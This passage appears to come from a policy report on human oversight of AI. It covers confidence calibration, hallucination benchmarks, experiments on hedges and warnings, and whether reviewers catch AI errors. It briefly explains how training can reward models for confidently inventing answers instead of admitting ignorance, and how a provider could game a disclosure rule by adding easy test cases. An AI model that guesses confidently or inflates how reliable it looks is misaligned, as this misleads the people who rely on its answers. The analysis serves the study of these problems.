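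Advocates of automation should find a right to appeal easier to accept than routine review. An officer who rereads the same file as the AI has no new information and may well be wrong to overrule it. An applicant who appeals can supply a fact that the AI did not have, such as a period of parental leave, which is a good reason to depart from its answer. But the right to appeal is worth little if the officer just repeats the AI's answer. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that the GDPR's right to human intervention comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. Appeals also cannot replace audits, because many people never learn that a decision was wrong.

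### Unusual cases

An AI that is better on average may be much worse for a few people. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 200 show a rare anatomy. The AI is right on 99% of the ordinary scans and 50% of the rare ones, so it makes 198 errors. Doctors are right on 96% of both kinds, so they make 400. But 100 of the AI's errors are on the rare scans, where doctors would make only eight. Sending only the rare scans to doctors would reduce the total to 106.

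The example counts against both leaving everything to the AI and having doctors review everything. The best arrangement divides the cases between them, as Rajpurkar and Topol propose, but the hospital has to know which scans show the rare anatomy. A random audit of 500 scans would find about ten errors, five of them among the ten or so scans with that anatomy. An auditor who counted only the total would think the system was excellent. To find the problem, she would have to sort the errors by type of patient, and she might not think to sort by this anatomy.

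Institutional critics can require accuracy figures for different groups of patients as part of the approval process. That works for groups somebody has thought of in advance. For other patients, a doctor who sees them may be the only person able to notice that something is odd.

### Is the evidence against oversight or against bad oversight?

Many reviewers work under conditions in which nobody could do well. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green himself pointed out that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Giving them fewer cases and more time might help, and his argument does not rule this out. Feedback and rewards for accuracy, which helped Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, might help too.

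*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish setups in which a person only monitors the system, takes a single action at the end, or goes back and forth with the machine. A loan officer who can only click "approve" or "refuse" has a much smaller part in the decision than one who can ask how the score would change if a late payment turned out to be an error. The paper argues that many failures of oversight lie outside the reviewer's control, and that UK and EU law concentrates on certain setups that may not achieve what lawmakers want. However, closer involvement makes it harder to tell whether the person or the machine was responsible for the result.

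The medical and economic evidence is also not final. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion holds only as long as radiologists keep making the same mistakes in combining evidence, and training might reduce those mistakes. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. A ban on overrides would prevent the mistakes of the majority, but it would also prevent that 10% from improving on the algorithm's decisions.

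Better design, however, helps only once it is in place. A hospital that cannot afford to give its radiologists more time gains nothing from knowing that unhurried radiologists would catch more errors. Green's demand for evidence seems right here, and it should apply equally to anyone who wants to remove the reviewer. A hospital that wants AI to read scans alone should have to show that the AI does better than its own doctors working under good conditions, not just exhausted ones.

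## Can AI systems report their own uncertainty accurately?

Rajpurkar and Topol propose dividing cases between doctors and AI, which requires some way to tell which of the AI's answers are doubtful. The AI's own confidence estimate is the obvious guide, and a duty to disclose uncertainty relies on the same estimate. Both uses fail if the estimate is wrong or doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

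### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To summarize calibration over a whole test, researchers usually calculate the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

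The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Each of the four invented systems below gives 200 answers and gets 150 right.

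| System | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on every answer | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 100 answers (70 right), 60% on the other 100 (80 right) | 20 points | 0.43 |
| C | 95% on 100 answers (95 right), 55% on the other 100 (55 right) | 0 points | 0.77 |
| D | 99% on 100 answers (95 right), 90% on the other 100 (55 right) | 19.5 points | 0.77 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. System B's average confidence of 75% matches its accuracy, but each figure is off by 20 points, and the answers it marks as safer are less accurate. System D is almost as badly calibrated as B, yet its figures are as good as C's for choosing what to check. Its provider could correct its calibration by replacing "99%" with "95%" and "90%" with "55%". Relabelling cannot help A, because its figures contain no information about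 which answers are wrong. Good discrimination is therefore harder for a provider to achieve than good calibration.

Good calibration across all cases can also hide a group that the system handles badly. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the AI is right on 99% of ordinary scans and 50% of the 200 that show a rare anatomy. If it printed "98%" beside every result, the figure would match its overall accuracy almost exactly but overstate its accuracy on the rare scans by 48 percentage points.

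### Four ways to get a figure

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can use the probability of the model's answer as its confidence. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for OpenAI's GPT-4 on such questions. After the model had learned from a large body of text, its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they closely matched how often it was right. They were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

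In free text, a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer, and a word may have a high probability only because it fits the sentence. When a model reasons at length before answering and its written reasoning ends in "so the answer is B", the letter B is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows that these probabilities can be much too high. In the paper's puzzle, a person describes one of 24 similar-looking pieces and an AI has to pick it out. The AI's probabilities for its choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right.

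Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. When Poelitz and colleagues separately asked for a probability for each candidate piece, the calibration error fell from 44 points to 15, but discrimination remained weak, with an AUROC of 0.65. The stated uncertainty of three OpenAI models rose, as it should, when instructions were vague. But when the set contained pieces easily confused with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the stated uncertainty barely changed. A doctor would face a similar danger if a rare disease looked like a common one and the AI was equally confident in both cases.

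Training can also distort stated confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a model can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many other contributors tested models on very hard questions and found extreme overconfidence. Most of the models, which are now old, had calibration errors above 70 points, as a model would if it claimed 80% confidence and was right less than 10% of the time.

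Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as a measure of its confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Any user who saw all three would know not to rely on them. For longer answers, the software has to group replies by meaning, because replies with different wording may agree.

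Asking a model the same question repeatedly takes more computing time and misses errors that the model makes consistently. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1. At least five of the ten answers were therefore the same wrong number, so measuring confidence by agreement would have given that number 50% or more. Many medical image classifiers always return the same result for the same scan, so simply running them again gives no information about their uncertainty.

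The remaining method is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Developers mark past answers as right or wrong, and the second model learns which patterns in the questions, the answers or the first model's internal activity are associated with mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this internal activity contains signals about whether an answer is accurate. The second model can correct for systematic overconfidence, but it needs marked answers that resemble the cases it will be used on. It may miss new kinds of error, and its predictions may become unreliable when the provider updates the first model.

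### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace confident false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen someone's birthday cannot work it out. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

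Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. On such a test, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training a model to do well on these tests teaches it to guess.

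They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and setting the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 2.

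| Threshold *t* | Cost of a mistake | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 75%, a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, and one with a 60% chance should decline. Under ordinary marking, both should answer. A test for medical advice could set a higher threshold than a test for brainstorming.

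The rule removes a reason to guess, but it does not give the model a good estimate of *p*. A model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers will either give both or withhold both. The argument about incentives is also incomplete, because people who rate answers would still reward a confident tone even if the marking of every test changed.

Some theorists doubt that any marking scheme can eliminate false statements. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses a proof that no language model can avoid them on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would make no errors but would be of little use for questions not on the list.

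### How often the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The questions cover subjects including health and law, and the models cannot search for the answers. The firm reports a "hallucination rate". bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) explains that this is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. Those questions also include ones the model declined or answered only in part.

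In late October 2026, the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows more facts does not necessarily guess less. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, bb.lv reports.

The rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so it is easy to misread. Of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 6. About 61% of its full answers were right.

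Gemini 4 Carbon did far better with about the same amount of knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives its score on Artificial Analysis's overall index as 54. The index runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, that score and a hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, which would mean about 93% of its full answers were right. The firm revised the test between April and October, so the comparison is approximate, but a revision is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

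Gemini 4 Carbon must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. This is strong evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models cannot monitor their own uncertainty at all. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Some models can evidently recognise many gaps in their factual knowledge, but they may still be unable to put an accurate percentage on a diagnosis.

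A model can also get a low hallucination rate by being too cautious, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The overall index avoids this problem because such a model would earn no points. However, the index deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 under Kalai and colleagues' rule. A model would gain by answering a medical question even if it had only a 51% chance of being right, which is far too low for a doctor who could order another test.

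Developers now have more reason to discourage models from guessing. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though most of the ranking still depends on other tests. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when AA-Omniscience began, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. Scores have risen since then, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changes in marking.

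The rate can also change abruptly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, compared with 92% for its predecessor, although accuracy had risen only modestly. Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, and the rate fell from 60% to 54% (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). A hospital could test one model before buying it and have a different one by the time its doctors had learned to use it.

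### Right once, but not every time

A single correct answer can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. Most tests measure whether a model can solve a problem once. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions that test whether a model gets each one right every time, even when the wording or details change slightly. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports that leading models have improved significantly on the exam over six months, but it is still collecting everyday questions that they get wrong.

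Errors that come and go are easier to catch than consistent ones, because repeating or rewording the question can expose them. Agreement-based methods do this by checking whether the answers match. A confidence figure based on single tries would hide these intermittent errors.

In professional work, a model may be much more likely to answer a question correctly once than to answer it correctly every time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, a model would need to be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt to get that score. An analyst who tried the model once on a few spreadsheets could easily overestimate its reliability.

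### What a regulator could verify

A regulator can check a confidence figure when the right answer becomes known soon and experts agree on it, as with diagnoses that a biopsy can settle or whether a cited court case exists. Scale AI already calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which older models were highly overconfident. A regulator could do the same with a hidden set of scans and use the same data to calculate discrimination.

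It takes many cases to verify that a system's high confidence is justified. Among 100 answers marked "99%", a well-calibrated system would make one error on average, and a system that was right 97% of the time would make three. Chance alone could produce that difference. With 2,000 such answers, the expected numbers of errors are 20 and 60, which are much easier to tell apart. A regulator would need a similar number of answers for each group of patients, and for a rare disease there may not be enough cases.

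The test's official answers must also be right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) warns that mistakes in these answers can affect how models rank. If 5% of them were wrong, a system that was right 99% of the time, and reported 99% confidence, would appear to be right only about 94% of the time, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that it was overconfident.

A lender can compare predicted and actual repayment for the loans it approved, but not for the applicants it refused. A disputed point of law may have no agreed answer, so nobody can establish whether "80% confident" was accurate, though a regulator could still check whether the cited cases exist and contain the quoted passages. When a page of advice comes with a single percentage, the reader cannot tell which claims the percentage covers.

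A provider could comply with a badly written rule by printing the system's average accuracy beside every answer, as System A does. If the rule also required good discrimination, the provider could add easy cases to the test. Suppose a system states 75% confidence on each of 100 hard cases and gets 75 right. Its AUROC is 0.5. If the provider adds 100 easy cases, which the system answers correctly with 100% confidence, the AUROC rises to 0.79 and the calibration error stays at zero. The stated confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on the hard cases, where a doctor needs help.

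A system can also report a score as a probability when it isn't one. *The Number that Knocks* (2026), by the newsletter writer 17sog, draws on Chicago Tribune reporting to describe software that Illinois bought in 2016 to identify children at risk. The software gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury. If those figures had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the children would have died or been seriously injured without intervention. The software also failed to flag children whose deaths later made the news, and the state ended the programme in December 2017.

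To rule out such figures, a regulator would have to define what the percentage refers to, choose the test cases itself, and require results for hard cases and for each important patient group. It could also set a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, then check that the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered was above it, and count how many questions the system declined. The provider would have to repeat the test after every significant update.

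## Do people make better decisions when told how uncertain the AI is?

Accurate confidence figures are useful only if they help people make better decisions. Showing that people trusted the AI less is not enough, because a blanket warning can make them reject more right answers than wrong ones, as in the earlier 100-question example. Disclosure helps people choose which advice to accept only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

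### When trust changes but accuracy does not

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of confidence scores. In it, 72 online workers used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw a confidence score showing how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

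Showing people the AI's confidence scores changed their trust as intended, but made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers. People who saw the scores chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when its confidence was below 60%. People who didn't see the scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level.

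The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, which was more accurate at every level of confidence. People seldom disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, so their extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own answers were no better than the AI's.

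The same confidence figure can help one user and harm another, depending on how accurate each is without the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of the 100 cases it marks as doubtful. A user who would get 80 of them right alone gets 20 more right by ignoring the AI than by following it, while a user who would get 55 right alone gets five fewer. The experiment had only nine participants in each of its eight versions, which is too few to rule out a small gain.

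Language models raise the same problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance (0.5). The models' text did not convey uncertainty that their probabilities contained.

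In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's real confidence. People's estimates rose with the confidence the phrase expressed. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate a model that reported its uncertainty accurately. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

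Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were still no more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so knowing when to doubt the model's answer did not help them choose a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

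Longer explanations made matters slightly worse. People were more confident in explanations of roughly 60 to 115 words than in shorter ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty. The extra length did not help them spot errors. A provider that met a disclosure duty by writing longer explanations could therefore increase over-reliance.

### When people can check the answer

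Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a gain in accuracy. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

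| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. Because the AI was right half the time, the averages imply that these hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from roughly two-thirds to about half. People accepted nearly all the right answers either way. The hedges therefore helped people choose which answers to accept, and an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also attributes the gain to less over-reliance.

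The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). They had not learned which answers to doubt, so the hedges probably made them more careful with all the answers. They searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

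This extra checking was worthwhile because the AI was so often wrong. People with no AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did slightly better than people who had the AI and its hedges. The hedges undid most of the harm from an inaccurate AI, which is a smaller achievement than making an accurate one more useful. The same checking would find far fewer errors with an AI that was right nine times in ten.

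Still, people who doubted a medical answer could look it up, whereas the census participants could only guess. Passi and colleagues describe a similar contrast in work on highlighting. Marking the words that a model was least sure of more than doubled people's accuracy when they used the model to research cars, especially when the model was wrong. In a programming task, the same kind of highlighting brought no significant benefit, but programmers worked faster when the highlights marked code they would probably need to edit. Highlighting seems to help when it directs people to something they can check or fix.

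### Constant warnings and targeted hedges

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies to find out how people treat false answers from systems such as a company's service chatbot. Few of the studies examined these systems directly, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks. General warnings were among the easiest measures to introduce but had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students followed a chatbot's diagnostic advice to the same extent whether or not they saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes". An intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

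Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most studies measure only reliance, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, did not bother to check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

Bo and colleagues got the best result for a generic warning, using a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the AI's advice and adapt it to their problem. On law-school logic questions, the disclaimer raised acceptance of good advice and lowered acceptance of bad advice. Highlighting uncertain words, or hinting at the answer without stating it, lowered acceptance of both.

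A targeted hedge is harder to produce but can be more effective. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded dialogues in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Participants took that person's role and decided whether to accept the AI's move. About 36% of the moves were right. One group could see the board, but the others relied on the AI's messages. People who saw only the original messages accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. The remaining groups also saw a precise description of the piece, either alone or with hedges on some moves.

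| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions: plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Same advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Same advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Poelitz and colleagues, puzzle moves: original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
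| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The figures can be compared only within each experiment. The logic results cover people whose first answer differed from the AI's, while the puzzle results record what people said they would do about a move.

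The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weaker than it looks. Each person answered only two logic questions. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons, across both of their tasks, of how well people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Only this one was statistically significant, and a single such result could easily be luck. The final answers were also no more accurate with the disclaimer than without it. Across all versions, people got 46% of answers right, but they would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Their confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

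The best puzzle result shows what hedges could achieve, but no provider could copy the method, because the researchers used the answer key to choose which moves to hedge. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have picked out wrong moves almost as well.

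The misplaced hedges appear to have made decisions worse. People accepted right moves that carried a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. They accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than with the description alone, 62% compared with 56%. That rise may be chance, but it would fit with people taking a missing hedge as a sign of safety. Overall, the results with these hedges did not differ significantly from those with the description alone, so the harm is likely but not certain.

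The realistic hedges would cause more needless hesitation if the AI were more accurate. If 90 in 100 moves were right and people reacted to the hedges in the same way, they would hesitate over about 17 more right moves than with the description alone, while stopping less than one additional wrong move.

Simply describing the piece brought a solid improvement. The description let people compare what the AI had done with what they had asked for, even though it revealed nothing about the AI's uncertainty. Some providers might prevent more errors by making answers specific enough to check than by adding questionable confidence signals.

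### Numbers or words

Even a provider with a good signal of uncertainty has to choose how to express it, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would use a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up.

| How the answer began | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
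| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People may rely less on a model that says it is "pretty sure" than on one that doesn't mention its certainty. They take "I'm not sure" almost as an instruction to ignore the answer, which is a bad outcome if such answers are right 60% of the time and they have no other source.

People broadly agree on which phrases express more confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people turned 14 phrases into probabilities, and their average estimates rose steadily from the weakest phrase to the strongest. Words can therefore convey which of two answers is more likely to be right, though they are less suited to distinguishing 80% from 90%.

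Numbers are more exact, and a regulator can check them. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants who used a language model to answer medical questions complained that they could not tell where its certainty figures came from, which made the figures hard to act on. One remedy is to state what a figure measures, as Zhang's team did when they told people how often the AI was right about similar cases.

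Whether uncertainty was expressed in numbers or words does not explain why disclosing it improved accuracy in some experiments but not others. Accuracy did not improve when people saw numbers in the census prediction task or phrases matched to the model's confidence in the multiple-choice task. In both tasks, people lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI when it was unsure.

The first-person hedges on medical questions also made people less willing to use the system again, but the impersonal hedges had no such effect. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the impersonal wording, which does less to improve accuracy. If a law required hedges but left the phrasing to providers, they might choose the less effective wording.

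### Labels for whole systems

A system's overall accuracy rate cannot show which of its answers to check, but it can help people avoid a bad system. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 330 people to make 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers varied the number of bad systems and showed some participants an accuracy score for each system.

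The labels were deliberately imperfect, giving high scores to every good system and a third of the bad ones. Real systems can similarly do well on a provider's tests but badly on a hospital's own patients. The larger the share of bad systems, the less a high score can be trusted.

| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems among those with a high score | Expected accuracy of a system with a high score | Extra right answers per ten decisions, with labels |
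|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels led people to delegate to better systems but did not significantly change how often they delegated. In the market where nine of the ten systems were bad, even systems with high scores were on average worse than people's own judgement, which earlier studies put at 50% to 60% on these tasks. People still delegated about a third of their decisions in that market.

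Another group had nine bad systems and one good one, with enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They delegated only 58% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. This under-reliance lost them about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust may explain it.

The bad systems in this experiment were far worse than anything a hospital would be likely to buy, so labels probably helped more than they would in practice. Labels may also increase over-reliance once a hospital has bought a system. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study of fake reviews in which telling people about an AI's high accuracy made them accept more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. People still did better overall because the AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were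 right only 51% of the time.

### Feedback, stakes and professional users

Feedback does not always teach people how to use these signals. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who received feedback and payment for right answers became more selective. But feedback after every decision was not enough in the census and market experiments. In the market, the set of systems changed each time, so nobody could learn which one to avoid, and people's estimates of how many were bad barely improved. The census participants could learn that low confidence meant more errors, but that did not make them better at predicting incomes. Feedback seems most useful when the AI makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly and the user can correct them.

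Laboratory participants have little at stake. Bo and colleagues paid an average bonus of seven cents, and Kim and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5. A doctor who could harm a patient has far more reason to act on a warning, so these experiments may understate the effect of disclosure. They could also overstate it, because people who know they are in an experiment may suspect a trick and be warier than a doctor at the end of a long shift.

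Higher stakes would help most where the problem is a lack of effort, because they might lead someone to open a source or reread an argument. They could not give the census participants knowledge they lacked or make a badly placed hedge accurate. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of the effects in these experiments, but it does not show that disclosure works for users who cannot judge the doubtful cases themselves.

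The largest gap in the evidence is the shortage of studies with professionals, who can often judge the AI's advice for themselves. Expertise does not guarantee that people will use uncertainty well, judging by two studies that Erlei and colleagues describe. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists made better decisions when the AI was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. This is discouraging because experts should have the most to add in uncertain cases. In the other, more encouraging study, endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, combined the AI's advice sensibly with their own judgement.

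### Which disclosure the evidence favours

Of the four kinds of disclosure, a confidence signal for each answer can most help a person decide what to accept. In the puzzle experiment, adding ideally targeted hedges to a precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves from 57% to 36%, while only slightly reducing acceptance of right ones. But a poor signal can make decisions worse. A law should therefore require such signals only where a provider has shown, in tests with the kind of people who will use the system, that the signals improve people's choices about which answers to accept, not just that the signals are well calibrated.

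The accuracy rate helps with a different decision, which system to choose, and it does not depend on the AI recognising its own mistakes. The market experiment supports requiring its disclosure everywhere, provided the figures come from cases like the buyer's own.

A model has to withhold many right answers to avoid errors when its confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence typically has an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. At that level, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers (at least 38 of the 75 in every 100) to cut its error rate to 5%. Newer models may do better, since Gemini 4 Carbon seems to decline mostly questions it would have got wrong.

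The generic warning has the weakest support, and a regulator should not accept it in place of the others. A description of where the system tends to fail would be a better use of the same space. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. Providers could write them from their existing test results, without asking the AI to judge its own uncertainty. For example, a radiologist told that a system often misses fractures in young children would know to examine those scans more closely.

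## Do human reviewers catch AI errors, and do they keep the skill to do so?

A radiologist who has read about where an AI system tends to fail still has to notice when it fails on a particular scan. Lawmakers who require human oversight assume that she will usually catch the error, and that she will still be able to after years of working with the system. Researchers have tested many times whether reviewers catch errors, but they have hardly begun to test whether reviewers keep that ability.

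*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible goals for human oversight, each more demanding than the last: taking over when a system fails, finding and correcting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the AI would alone. Most of the pooled evidence is about the third goal.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which researchers conventionally call small. The combination did better than people working without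 AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

These two results apply to different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. If lawmakers are deciding whether a doctor must approve what the AI recommends, they should compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone, and the doctors using it often do worse.

The average conceals large differences:

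| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

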